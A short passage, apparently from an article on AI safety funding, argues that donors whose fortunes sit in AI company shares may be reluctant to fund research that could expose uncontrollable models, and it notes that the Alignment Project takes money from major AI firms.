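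This hedge fails when the shares fall for a reason that makes safety research more necessary, such as a serious accident or evidence that a company can't control its models. A project that found such evidence might also reduce its own donors' wealth. Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell" if alignment proves too hard, and a donor with a fortune in AI shares may be less eager to fund such a warning. Governments and donors with other sources of wealth are therefore valuable even when they give less, although the Alignment Project also takes money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
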